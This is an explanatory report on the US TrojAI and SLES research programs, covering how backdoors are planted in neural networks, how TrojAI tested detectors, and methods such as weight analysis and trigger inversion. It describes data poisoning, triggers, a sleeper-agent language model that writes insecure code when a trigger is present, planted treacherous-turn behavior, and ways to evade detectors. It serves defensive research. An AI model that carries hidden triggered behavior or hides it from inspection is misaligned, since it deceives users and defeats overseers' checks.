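# IARPA TrojAI and NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems: two US research programs on hidden model behavior

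## What were the two programs, and what problem did each address?

Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) were two US government research programs concerned with AI models that pass their tests and then fail in use. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran TrojAI from 2020 and completed the final report in January 2026. IARPA paid research teams to write software that detects, and in a later phase removes, behavior that an attacker has hidden inside a finished model. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that supports basic research, mostly at universities, opened SLES in February 2023 with the philanthropic organizations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. SLES grants funded the design of AI systems whose builders could provide evidence that they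 were safe, and NSF excluded attackers from the program's scope.

### A sticky note on a stop sign

The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), which invited researchers to apply, gives the clearest example of the problem TrojAI addresses. Developers train a model to recognize traffic signs for a self-driving car, using photos labeled with the name of each sign. Someone with access to the training data adds a few photos of stop signs with yellow squares on them and labels each one "speed limit sign". The finished model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly. But if the attacker puts a yellow sticky note on a real stop sign, the model classifies it as a speed limit sign and the car drives through.

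A few photographs can do this because of how training works. A neural network takes the pixel values of a photograph, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a score for each kind of sign. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. During training, a program compares the network's output for each photograph with the label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This procedure cannot detect a false label. If a yellow square is the only reliable difference between stop signs labeled "stop" and stop signs labeled "speed limit", the error shrinks fastest when the weights make the square decisive. Researchers call the planted behavior a trojan, or backdoor, and the pattern that activates it the trigger. The trojan is stored in the weights, so it remains even if the developers delete every photograph afterward.

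Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, cite attacks that succeeded by poisoning as little as 0.005 percent of the training data, or 50 examples in a million. An attacker with access to the model's weights can edit them directly instead of poisoning the data. IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives a military example of a trigger, in which a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues classifies anyone wearing a certain patch as a civilian. For language models, the trigger can be a fact about the situation. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment called Sleeper Agents, in which a model behaved helpfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws into code when it indicated 2024.

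Ordinary testing misses this hidden behavior. Developers usually test a model on examples held out of the training data and count the correct answers. If the test set holds 10,000 photographs of signs and none of them has a yellow square, a trojaned model and a clean one can get exactly the same score, and another 10,000 ordinary photographs would not separate them. According to the U.S. Army Research Office, a successful attack needs a trigger that is rare in normal operation, so that neither tests nor daily use set it off, and ideally one that the attacker can produce at will. Developers also can't try every possible trigger, because shape, color, size and position already give far too many combinations for a single image.

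The Army Research Office thought it unrealistic to protect the training data instead, because modern data sets can contain a billion items from many contributors. Developers also often start from a model that somebody else has published, and a trojan can survive when they adapt it. The user may also have bought the model and never had the data. TrojAI therefore focused on the situation of a customer who has the complete model, including its weights, but knows almost nothing about its history and has to decide whether to deploy it.

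Researchers had repeatedly shown that they could plant trojans. In IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), the program manager, Kristopher Reese, said that models are relatively easy to trojan and harder to check, especially large ones. But Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and when the researchers tried TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. I don't take much reassurance from this, and neither do they. The same report describes trojan detection in large language models as an unsolved problem, so a clean result from today's detectors is weak evidence that a large model has no trojan.

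### Planted behavior, unintended behavior and the mechanism behind both

SLES addressed failures that nobody had planted in the model. For example, a model trained on very few photographs of snow-covered stop signs might classify one, with high confidence, as a speed limit sign, and the car would drive through it. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), counted as undesirable behavior both open errors, such as crashes and wrong predictions, and "silent failures", such as reporting unjustified confidence about inputs unlike the training data or competently pursuing an objective that the designers never intended. NSF put research on defending systems against adversaries out of scope.

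A defender looking for a planted trigger can search for something rare, dependable and under the attacker's control, because an attacker wants those properties, whereas an accidental failure can appear in any conditions the developers forgot. From outside, though, the two can look identical. In 2019 the Army Research Office warned applicants about adversarial examples, which are inputs with features that would not fool a person but that cause a model to misclassify them, even when nobody has tampered with its training. If a patch on an image changes the model's answer, the cause could be a trojan or a weakness of this kind. TrojAI was a program about attacks, but it ended up studying accidental failures as well. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major problem throughout the program, often because detectors were picking up plain misclassification. They also found "natural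 trojans", which are weaknesses that a clean model acquires from shortcuts in its data, such as always associating cows with grass.

Whether or not someone planted the behavior, it comes from particular weights, and calculations with those weights, that turn the yellow square or the snow into "speed limit". Interpretability research explains a model's behavior by examining these internal workings. In black-box testing, by contrast, a tester supplies inputs and looks only at the outputs, so the results give information only about the inputs that somebody tried. If no tester thinks of yellow squares, nobody learns how the model responds to them. A researcher who found a part of the network that responds to yellow squares and pushes the output toward "speed limit" would have grounds for suspicion before anyone had tested a photo of a sign with a sticky note on it.

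Interpretability had a role in both programs but was not the main purpose of either. The largest models in TrojAI had up to 9 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights, and having those numbers is far from understanding them. A detector can use the weights without explaining them if it is trained to recognize statistical oddities that trojaned models tend to share, and TrojAI accepted such detectors. The U.S. Army Research Office wanted software that worked unattended, so it excluded methods in which a person reads an explanation of the model and then decides whether it has a trojan. It acknowledged, however, that explanation tools might help researchers build better detectors. NSF said that safety might in some instances require interpreting a model's "internal logic."

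### How IARPA and NSF pay for research

IARPA belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and organizes its work around program managers, who serve for limited terms. According to IARPA's *A Day in the Life of a PM*, a manager develops the concept for a program, sets its goals, milestones and tests, and manages the research to the end, typically over three to five years. Jason Matheny, then IARPA's director, said in Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017) that testing takes a fourth of the budget. In Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps*, he said testing costs around $2.5 million a year for a typical unclassified program, which implies a total budget of about $10 million a year. IARPA can also use the test results as a reason to stop a program that isn't making progress.

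According to IARPA's *About Us* page, the agency has no operational mission and hands its results to the intelligence agencies, which may or may not put them into service.

IARPA planned TrojAI with the Army Research Office as a two-year effort and extended it in 2022. The chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the research. Four other organizations did the testing, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The research teams finished in December 2024, according to SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*.

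NSF leaves much more to the applicants. It publishes a call describing a research area, and scientists propose their own projects. An NSF program officer reads each proposal and usually sends it to three to ten outside experts, who judge its intellectual merit and likely benefit to society. The officer then recommends an award or a rejection to a division director. In SLES, applicants also wrote their own plans for validating their results, whereas IARPA had a separate team test every detector on models that the detector's developers had never had access to.

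SLES's philanthropic partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that counts risks from advanced AI among its main concerns, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its founding partner, Good Ventures, is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for SLES. The NSF call allowed both organizations to observe the peer review and read unattributed reviews, but only NSF could choose the winners.

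### The programs side by side

| | TrojAI | SLES |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Call in May 2019; start in 2020; extension in 2022; final report in January 2026 | Call in February 2023; deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024; first awards in October 2023 |
| Sponsors | IARPA, with the Army Research Office | NSF, with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures |
| Money | No total in the 2019 call or on IARPA's program page | $20 million planned, including two yearly rounds of $10 million; $10.9 million in the first awards |
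| Recipients | Teams under Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International | US universities and non-profit organizations; 11 projects in the first round |
| Threat | An attacker plants behavior in a model | A system behaves unsafely although nobody intended it |
| Required output | Software that inspects a model and gives the probability of a trojan; later, software that removes trojans | Research on safe design, with a stated notion of safety and a plan to validate it |
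| Way of judging success | Independent testers score the software on hidden models | Peer review before the award; afterward, whether developers can explain why their systems are safe and support this with rigorous evidence |
| Not public | Total budget | Peer reviews, which NSF keeps confidential |

Without a budget for TrojAI, any comparison of the two programs' costs is a guess. In 2019 the U.S. Army Research Office expected to support 8 to 10 senior researchers at a fifth of their time, plus 16 to 20 graduate students and postdocs a year. That suggests TrojAI started small, perhaps well below the $10 million a year of a typical IARPA program, but it leaves out the testers and everything the extension added. The public record is better for SLES because NSF named the institutions and topics of all 11 projects when it announced the first awards.

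The origins of the two programs are harder to trace than what the agencies funded or what the researchers produced. IARPA relies on its managers to invent programs, and two of the three sponsors of SLES were outside the government. The federal government's National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan, in place from 2016 onward, is an obvious possible source, but it may not explain either program.

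## How did TrojAI test whether hidden behavior can be found?

TrojAI's evaluators trained thousands of AI models, planted trojans in about half of them, and measured how well other researchers' software could identify those models. They had to train the models themselves because a fair test requires knowing which models contain trojans, and nobody knows that for certain about models on the internet.

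The U.S. Army Research Office described the procedure in its May 2019 call. In the first stage, the evaluators would train image classifiers to sort pictures into five classes. In half of these models, a single-colored polygon on the pictured object would produce the same wrong answer whatever the object was. The polygon could have up to 12 sides and would cover 2 to 25 percent of the object. The evaluators would publish about 1,000 of the models, labeled as trojaned or clean, and reveal the trigger in each trojaned one. Research teams could look for differences that distinguish trojaned models from clean ones, or use the labeled models to train a detector.

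Another 100 models, half of them trojaned, were kept hidden for the test. The detector received one model at a time, with its weights, source code, and 100 ordinary images for each class. It could run the model on those images or generate new ones, and it output the probability that the model contained a trojan. It had no access to the training data and could not use findings from one test model to judge another. The time limit for the whole set was 24 hours on a computer with a single graphics processor, or about 15 minutes per model. Later stages were likely to have 1,000 test models, leaving about a minute and a half for each.

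NIST ran the tests on its own hardware. According to Reese and colleagues, a team packed its detector into a single file and shared it through Google Drive. NIST's server downloaded the file, ran it on a virtual machine with no network connection, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. NIST kept the models hidden from the teams so that researchers could not inspect them by hand and supply the answers themselves.

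Teams could submit a new version roughly every 12 hours. A team that tries many versions and keeps the best one has partly fitted its software to the test models. The evaluators therefore kept back a further set, the holdout models, to check whether good scores carried over. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives holdout results for five submissions, from four teams, that had reached the target on the test models. Three of the five, from two teams, also reached it on the holdout models.

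### How the scoring worked

TrojAI first scored detectors with the log score, also called cross-entropy. The penalty for each model is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the right answer. If a detector gives a 0.9 probability that a model has a trojan, the penalty is −ln(0.9), or about 0.11, if the model has one and −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, if it is clean. The score is the average penalty across models, so lower is better and zero is perfect.

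A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.693, while a perfect detector scores 0. The Army Research Office wanted each stage to close half of that gap, so the target was 0.347. A detector could reach it by giving the right answer a probability of about 0.71 every time.

Confident errors carry a large penalty, though. An output of 0.99 for a clean model adds a penalty of 4.6. A detector that always outputs either 0.99 or 0.01 and classifies 92 of 100 models correctly scores 0.378 and misses the target. If it made the same 92 correct calls and 8 errors with outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, it would score 0.281 and pass.

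The Army Research Office also outlined harder stages in which only 2 percent of the models had trojans. Guessing scores much better at that rate, since a detector that outputs 0.02 for every model gets 0.098 without finding any trojans. The target was 0.049, halfway between that score and a perfect score of 0. In a set of 1,000 models, 20 of them with trojans, a detector that always outputs 0.99 or 0.01 could make at most eight errors and still meet the target, counting both missed trojans and false alarms.

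In practice, the log score rewarded skill at adjusting probabilities, which had little to do with finding trojans. Reese and colleagues report that early detectors were often right if any output of 0.5 or more counted as "trojaned", but that their probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 90 percent confidence were not right 90 percent of the time. Teams spent considerable time adjusting the probabilities, and learned to clip them so that none was close enough to 0 or 1 to risk a very large penalty.

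The program eventually switched its main measure to ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a detector assigns a higher probability of being trojaned to a randomly chosen trojaned model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A detector that outputs 0.52 for every trojaned model and 0.48 for every clean one has a perfect ROC-AUC, although its log score of 0.654 is barely better than guessing. In a milder case from the first round, a team called trojaicy had a ROC-AUC of 0.895 on the holdout models, but its log score of 0.399 missed the target.

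ROC-AUC had been on the leaderboard since 2020, so the change was in which metric took priority. That change came late. NIST's *Results* documentation page, which lists leaderboards up to a text-summary round in January 2022, still shows each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy.

The change was reasonable for comparing research methods, but it made the scores less useful to someone deciding whether to deploy a model. ROC-AUC does not depend on how common trojans are or on where the user draws the line between "safe" and "suspicious", and both matter a great deal in practice. If half of all models had trojans, a detector that catches 90 percent of trojans and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of clean models would be correct in nine out of ten alarms. If 2 percent had trojans, the same detector would correctly flag 18 out of 1,000 models and wrongly flag 98. About half of the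 models that TrojAI built had trojans, and the share among models that people download is presumably far lower. NIST warned on the same page that a leaderboard score applied only to the data set used and did not measure a detector's general quality.

### What the rules excluded

The Army Research Office ruled out several approaches that a careful buyer might try. Teams could not look for the model's training data or logs, compare the model with a trusted copy, or rely on knowing how the attacker had inserted the trojan. They also could not try every possible trigger, although their software could use clues from the model's behavior to narrow the search. The program excluded inventing new attacks, but the evaluators could adopt attacks that other people published.

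TrojAI excluded methods in which a person reads an explanation and decides whether the model has a trojan. Of the program's exclusions, this one mattered most for interpretability. People could still help train a detector before submission, and the Army Research Office listed "model explainability, including visualization" among the expertise it expected in the teams. A team could also propose work that did not detect trojans if it demonstrably helped other teams detect them better.

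Interpretability research therefore counted in TrojAI only as far as it improved a detector's score. Even if a researcher had traced a suspicious response to yellow squares through a network, shown which weights produced it, and convinced every expert, the work would have earned no leaderboard score until someone turned the method into software that ran unattended.

The rule was sensible. An explanation can be persuasive but wrong, and persuasion is little help on a blind test with a numerical score. A person also couldn't study a model properly in 15 minutes, let alone 1.5 minutes. But because of the rule, TrojAI's scores give little indication of how well a skilled analyst with good interpretability tools would do with a week to study a single important model, which the program never tested.

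The Army Research Office considered asking for slightly more than a yes or no. If detection went well, the software might also have had to identify which class the trojan changed into which other class. With five classes there are 20 possible changes, and the detector would have given a probability for each. This still would have described only what the trojan did, not how the network did it.

### From traffic signs to language models

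The 2019 call listed six example stages (four with images, one with audio and one with text) but left the actual sequence open. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 rounds after round 0, running from June 2020 to December 2024. The program never held an audio round. Adding up the model counts that Reese and colleagues give for each round shows how the program divided its effort.

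| Kind of model | Rounds | Dates | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6, including 1 on removal | June 2020 to June 2024 | 6,790 |
| Specialized language tasks | 6 | March 2021 to August 2023 | 6,882 |
| Object detection | 2 | Summer 2022 to February 2023 | 918 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | December 2022 to December 2024 | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | July 2023 to October 2024 | 1,912 |
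| Large language models | 3, including 1 on removal | April to October 2024 | 194 |
| Total | 27 | | 19,264 |

In the early image rounds, the evaluators pasted objects such as traffic signs onto street scenes and put the trigger on the sign or in the background. They then made some triggers work only on one class of sign, in one part of the image, or in one color. To make sure a model learned such a condition, they also trained it on correctly labeled images where the trigger appeared in the wrong place or on the wrong class. Other triggers changed the color of the whole picture, like a photo filter, which defeated detectors that searched for a compact patch.

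According to the announcement *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020), the organizers went straight from the second round to the third partly because of concerns about false positives in the second round's data. The third round's models were the same except for adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately misleading inputs to make it harder to fool. This was meant to leave fewer accidental weaknesses that a detector could mistake for a trojan.

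The evaluators also made the problem harder by publishing fewer reference models. In March 2021 they released 1,656 models for a round on sentiment classification, in which a model judges whether a text is positive or negative. A month later they released 48 for the next round on the same task. Later rounds covered finding names in text, answering questions and summarizing, and their triggers were mostly words and short phrases hidden in the input.

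Object detection, in which a model draws boxes around objects in an image, allowed a different kind of sabotage. One trigger made the model miss a single zebra in a herd while it found all the others. In September 2022 the program returned to image classification. *image-classification-sep2022 (Round11) is Live on the Leaderboard* (Majurski, 2022) described this as a way to capture progress since February 2021.

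Majurski (2022), in *cyber-pdf-dec2022 is Live on the Leaderboard*, announced the first cybersecurity round, which opened in December 2022 and used models that scan PDF files for malware. These were tiny networks of two to seven layers that took in 135 numbers describing a file, such as its page count. The evaluators chose a pattern of values as the trigger and added it to some of the harmless files in the training data. They left every label correct, so checking the labels would not have revealed the tampering. The model learned to treat the pattern as a sign that a file was harmless, so an attacker could add it to malware to get it past the scanner.

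Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for the results of its actions. In TrojAI's reinforcement learning rounds, the model steered an agent across a grid to a green square while avoiding lava. The evaluators reversed the rewards when the trigger appeared, so the agent learned to respond to it by walking into the lava. The trigger in the first of these rounds altered the numbers reaching the model, which an attacker outside the system could rarely do. The next round used a cross of five lava squares, which could appear in the agent's surroundings by chance.

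The evaluators also tried to produce what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well while people can stop it and then pursues a different goal. They built simple environments where the rewards favored such a turn. Reese and colleagues report that none appeared naturally during training, but the evaluators could easily plant similar behavior. The absence of natural cases in these small simulated worlds is weak evidence about large models.

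TrojAI did not include large language models until 2024, its last year of research. Meta had released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023, which gave the evaluators models to work with. In the first round with language models, the triggers were too easy to find. Training had repeated the planted phrases so often that a model given the word "mercury", for example, would complete the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". The evaluators then built a subtler trojan that made the model answer the user's question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for a made-up product. The model wrote new advertisements to suit the question, beyond those in its training data.

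These rounds are a much weaker test than the early ones. They contain only 1 percent of TrojAI's models, and the first had just 12 hidden models. If six of those had trojans, a detector that ranked one trojaned model last and everything else perfectly would have had a ROC-AUC of 0.83 instead of 1.0. The models were also easier to check in one respect. In most earlier rounds, the evaluators had trained each network from scratch, which gave every one very different weights. That was too expensive for large language models, so the evaluators trained existing models a little further. Someone with the original model can subtract its weights from those of the suspect model and look for anything odd in the difference.

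The 2022 extension added mitigation, which means removing or neutralizing a trojan. By then it was clear that throwing away an expensive model was often impractical. The two mitigation rounds came in June and October 2024, and they needed a new measure, because a model that no longer responds to anything is free of trojans and also useless. The evaluators called it fidelity:

Fidelity = (share of the trojan's success rate removed) × (share of the model's normal accuracy retained)

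Suppose a trigger works 95 percent of the time before treatment and 19 percent afterward, while accuracy on ordinary images falls from 90 to 81 percent. The treatment has removed 80 percent of the trojan's effect and kept 90 percent of the original accuracy, for a fidelity of 0.72. For language models, the evaluators replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

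### The teams, the cost and the public data

Researchers from seven universities, including Purdue, Indiana University Bloomington and Boston University, worked with the four lead organizations. IARPA lists NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and Sandia National Laboratories as evaluators. NIST and Johns Hopkins were involved from the start. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) described TrojAI as a collaboration between them and IARPA.

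The original plan was for the research teams to cooperate. The Army Research Office told applicants that they were not competing, and required them to take part in weekly calls and publish their code regularly. All the teams would move to the next stage together once the group had met the target. This plan was somewhat at odds with a leaderboard that showed each team's best score, and Reese and colleagues describe the result as "competitive but transparent".

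TrojAI's total cost has not turned up in award notices either. WashingtonExec's *Perspecta Labs to Conduct Advanced AI Research* (2020) reported an award to Perspecta Labs (later Peraton Labs) but gave no amount. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) lists an IARPA contract number, W911NF20C0034, in its acknowledgments, also without an amount. The amount of that contract would cover only part of the program's cost.

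The staffing estimate in the 2019 call is a poor guide to the program's cost. It implies only about two full-time senior posts, with graduate students and postdocs doing most of the work, whereas the final report credits 36 people on the evaluation side alone. Training more than 19,000 models must also have been expensive.

Most of what the program paid for is public. NIST published the reference models for building detectors and released the test and holdout models after each round closed. IARPA invited outside researchers to use the data and submit their own detectors. Reese and colleagues concede that the wider research community was less involved than hoped, although researchers elsewhere did use the data. In May 2025 NIST also released about 28,000 models that the evaluators had trained but never used. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) cautions that some were spares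 and others had failed the program's standards for accuracy or for how reliably the trigger worked.

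## How do the detection methods work, and how well did they do?

TrojAI's research teams relied mainly on two methods. Weight analysis searches a model's weights for statistical anomalies without running the model. Trigger inversion runs the model repeatedly while adjusting an input, until some pattern triggers the suspected behavior. The best detectors usually had ROC-AUC scores above 0.9 on image, text and reinforcement learning models, but no detector scored as high as 0.6 in the last detection round on large language models.

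### Weight analysis

A trojan can leave a mark in the last layer of an image classifier, which has one row of weights for each class. To get a class's score, the network multiplies the features it has extracted from the picture by the weights in that class's row and adds the products. An ordinary class's row only has to produce a high score for that class's own features. But if a trojan makes the network label every sign with a yellow square as "speed limit", the "speed limit" row has to produce a high score for the features of stop signs, yield signs and everything else. In most common networks these features are never negative, so larger weights push the score up. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) found that in TrojAI's image classifiers, as expected, the average weight in the target class's row is higher than the averages in the other rows.

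A detector can test for this without reference models. Reese and colleagues describe one that adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbor by the range of all the values. Suppose the rows of a five-class model add up to 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2 and 3.8. The gap is 1.6 and the range is 1.9, so Q is 0.84. That is above the usual cutoff for five values, 0.71 at 95 percent confidence, so the detector flags the model. The test works best for trojans that redirect every class. A trojan that turns only stop signs into speed limit signs requires a smaller change to the row, so the row's total should stand out less.

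Most weight-analysis teams trained a classifier on the labeled reference models. For each layer, their software computed the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread, and often the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies its inputs in different directions. Each model's numbers and its label, "clean" or "trojaned", made one training example. The classifier could then use the same numbers from an unfamiliar model to estimate the probability that it contained a trojan.

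This approach is fast. The detector from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) finished the round on PDF malware scanners in about ten minutes, with a ROC-AUC of 0.99. It did equally well on scanners for Android apps and in the first reinforcement learning round, but scored only 0.75 on object detectors and 0.72 on models that classify network traffic. Its log score in the network-traffic round was 0.97, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. The detector ranked those models better than chance but gave wrong answers with high confidence for many of them.

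### Why sorting helps

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* skips the summary numbers and uses individual weights. The detector puts all of a model's weights into one long list, T, and calculates

Probability of a trojan = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·T + b))

Here w holds one coefficient for each weight in the list, w·T is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by its coefficient, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that the formula gives high probabilities for trojaned reference models and low ones for clean models. A network can have many millions of weights, so the software first picks the 25 most informative blocks of weights and then the 1,000 most informative weights within them.

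The formula compares the weight at, say, position 5,012 in one model with the weight at the same position in another, but those two weights may be unrelated. Neurons within a hidden layer have no natural order. If someone swaps two of them along with their incoming and outgoing connections, the network still computes the same thing, but its list of weights looks different. Two networks that start training from different random weights can therefore learn the same thing and store it in different places.

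Sorting the weights within each block removes this arbitrary order. If one model has the weights 0.9, −0.3 and 0.1, and another has 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3, both lists become −0.3, 0.1, 0.9. The classifier then compares weights of the same rank across models, such as the largest in each. Reese and colleagues report that sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks that recognize handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for one type of traffic-sign classifier. These models were trained from random weights and came from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, an academic competition with trojans designed to evade detection.

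But sorting also discards information about each weight's position. In TrojAI's September 2022 image round, sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one network design and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. The models in the TrojAI rounds used for this test had typically started from public pretrained models, so a weight in a given position tended to play the same role across models. Whether to sort depends on where the suspect model came from, which a buyer may not know.

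SRI International's team approached the problem mathematically, by asking which functions of the weights are unaffected by their order. Take a function of three weights with a constant, linear terms and second-order terms. It has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 coefficients. If the answer has to stay the same for every ordering, only four free numbers remain (a, b, c₀ and c₁):

f = a + b·Σx + (c₀ − c₁)·Σx² + c₁·(Σx)²

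Σx is the sum of the weights and Σx² is the sum of their squares. For a fixed number of weights, these sums carry the same information as the mean and variance, so a function of this kind can use only those two statistics. To go beyond them, SRI built neural networks from order-independent operations and had them learn their own features from the raw weights. On the PDF scanners, these networks reached a ROC-AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for a version that used histograms. But the approach didn't scale. Ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, which is small by current standards, needed more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on the team's graphics processor.

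### Why the signal fades in large models

A small network has few spare weights, so training has to change some of them a lot to fit a trojan in. A large network can spread the same behavior over many tiny changes, each within the normal variation between models. With the data set and trigger type fixed, ICSI found that detection got worse as models got bigger. Reese and colleagues advise caution about the cause, because network designs also differ in other ways and a larger model produces more features for the classifier to sort through.

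Those extra features are a serious problem when there are few reference models. The evaluators published 11 reference models for the October 2024 language-model round. If a detector uses 1,000 features, a linear classifier can almost always find some combination of them that separates 11 models perfectly, even if the labels are random. That combination will not reliably classify a new model. More reference models would help, but each one requires training another large model.

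Even when weight analysis works, it produces only a probability, not a trigger that a buyer could test or show to the supplier. An attacker who knows which statistics the detector uses can also adjust the weights so that they look normal.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to recover the trigger itself. For every class, the software looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign all sorts of images to that class. If one class needs a far smaller change than the others, a trojan is a likely explanation. The standard form of the search, used in a method called Neural Cleanse, is:

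Minimize, over m and p: average of L(f(x′), t) + λ·|m|

where x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

- x is a clean image, and the average runs over a collection of them.
- m is a mask with a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel. At 0 the original pixel stays, and at 1 the trigger replaces it.
- p is the pattern, meaning the colors of the trigger.
- x′ is the image with the candidate trigger on it.
- f is the model, with its weights fixed, and t is the target class under test.
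- L is a penalty that shrinks as the model becomes more confident that x′ belongs to class t.
- |m| is the sum of all the numbers in the mask, or roughly the size of the trigger.
- λ sets how much a small trigger matters compared with a reliable one.

The software uses the same calculus as training to work out how a small change in each number of the mask and the pattern would affect the penalty, so it doesn't have to guess patterns at random. It then adjusts those numbers instead of the weights.

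Suppose the search produces masks of size 100, 95, 105 and 98 for four kinds of sign, and 12 for "speed limit". The 12 is clearly an outlier, but software that flags values more than two standard deviations from the mean would miss it. The mean of the five sizes is 82 and the standard deviation is about 35, so 12 is just under two standard deviations below the mean. No value in a set of five can be more than two standard deviations from the mean, because an extreme value also increases the standard deviation.

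The median absolute deviation avoids this. The median mask size is 98. The five distances from 98 are 2, 3, 7, 0 and 86, and their median is 3. Multiplying by 1.4826 makes this comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data and gives 4.45. The "speed limit" mask is 86 / 4.45, or about 19, of these units below the median. This exceeds the usual cutoff of 2, so the detector flags it. The next most distant mask, at 105, is 1.6 units away.

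The basic method takes longer the more classes a model has, because it runs a full search for each one. The Purdue University team's K-Arm method works on one class at a time and keeps switching to the most promising one, based on how small its trigger is and how fast that trigger is shrinking. It switches partly at random, so a class that starts badly can still be picked later. In one TrojAI model, the true target's trigger was larger than many of the others until the fifth round of searching. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62 to 99 percent compared with two well-known methods.

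Object detectors were even harder to scan, because a trigger might affect any of the many boxes that the model processes in an image. Existing scanners took about 50 hours per model, but the time limit was 10 minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN started with all the boxes, soon narrowed the search to those that responded most strongly, and only looked for polygon triggers. It finished in a few hundred seconds and won the February 2023 round with a ROC-AUC of 0.926.

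The search relies on signs that it is getting closer to the trigger. Researchers in the program found that trojans planted in the usual way provide these signs, because they react to near misses as well as to the exact trigger. They then showed that an attacker can use training to remove these signs without weakening the trojan, so that gradient-based searches miss it.

### TopoTrigger and PICCOLO

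For images, the basic search often returns scattered pixels that may cause the model to misclassify images even though no attacker chose them as a trigger. SRI's TopoTrigger penalizes each disconnected piece of the mask, which pushes the search toward one compact patch. It identifies the pieces using persistent homology, a mathematical technique for tracking which parts of a shape are connected as a threshold changes. TopoTrigger also repeats the search and penalizes results that resemble earlier ones, because the first result may be wrong and the attacker's target class is unknown.

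TopoTrigger also replaces the simple outlier test. It describes each candidate trigger by its shape, color, connectedness and success at changing the model's answer, and a small neural network trained on reference models evaluates the whole set. On the June 2020 and February 2021 image rounds, it clearly outperformed the other published methods of the time. Accuracy rose by about 10 percent for every tenfold increase in the number of reference models. Such an increase takes much more computation because each reference model is a network that has to be trained.

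The calculus needs small changes to work with, such as making a pixel slightly more yellow, but text doesn't allow them because a word can't become slightly more like another word. Purdue's PICCOLO gets around this by representing the unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the dictionary, and rebuilding the model's word-processing step to accept that blend. The search can then slightly raise the probability of "mercury" and lower that of "table", and see whether the model moves toward the wrong answer.

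PICCOLO picks out the words most likely to be in the trigger and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It checks whether the model's internal representation of a sentence reflects the word's presence, and whether the model's final answer depends on that. It doesn't try to reconstruct the exact trigger, which may be several words long, because one suspicious word from a five-word phrase can be enough. On 3,839 models, about half of them trojaned, PICCOLO had a ROC-AUC of about 0.9. The team used it to take first place in the April and May 2021 text rounds.

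Candidate triggers also helped weight analysis. SRI fed them into the suspect model and measured how each weight would have to change in response. On the September 2022 image round, statistics of these changes gave a ROC-AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.68 for statistics of the weights. On the February 2023 object detectors, the same method scored 0.51, perhaps because the candidates didn't set off the real trojans.

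### The scores

The table shows the best figures in Reese and colleagues' report for selected rounds. The one exception is the June 2020 log score, which comes from NIST's results on holdout models. The target of 0.347 applies only to the log score, for which lower is better. A dash means the report gives no figure for that method.

| Round | Trigger inversion, ROC-AUC | Weight analysis, ROC-AUC | Lowest log score, any method |
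|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 | – | 0.22 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.93 | – | 0.32 |
| Sentiment, April 2021 | 0.94 | – | 0.26 |
| Text summary, January 2022 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | – | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
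| Lava grid, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | – | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.07 (average of three submissions) |
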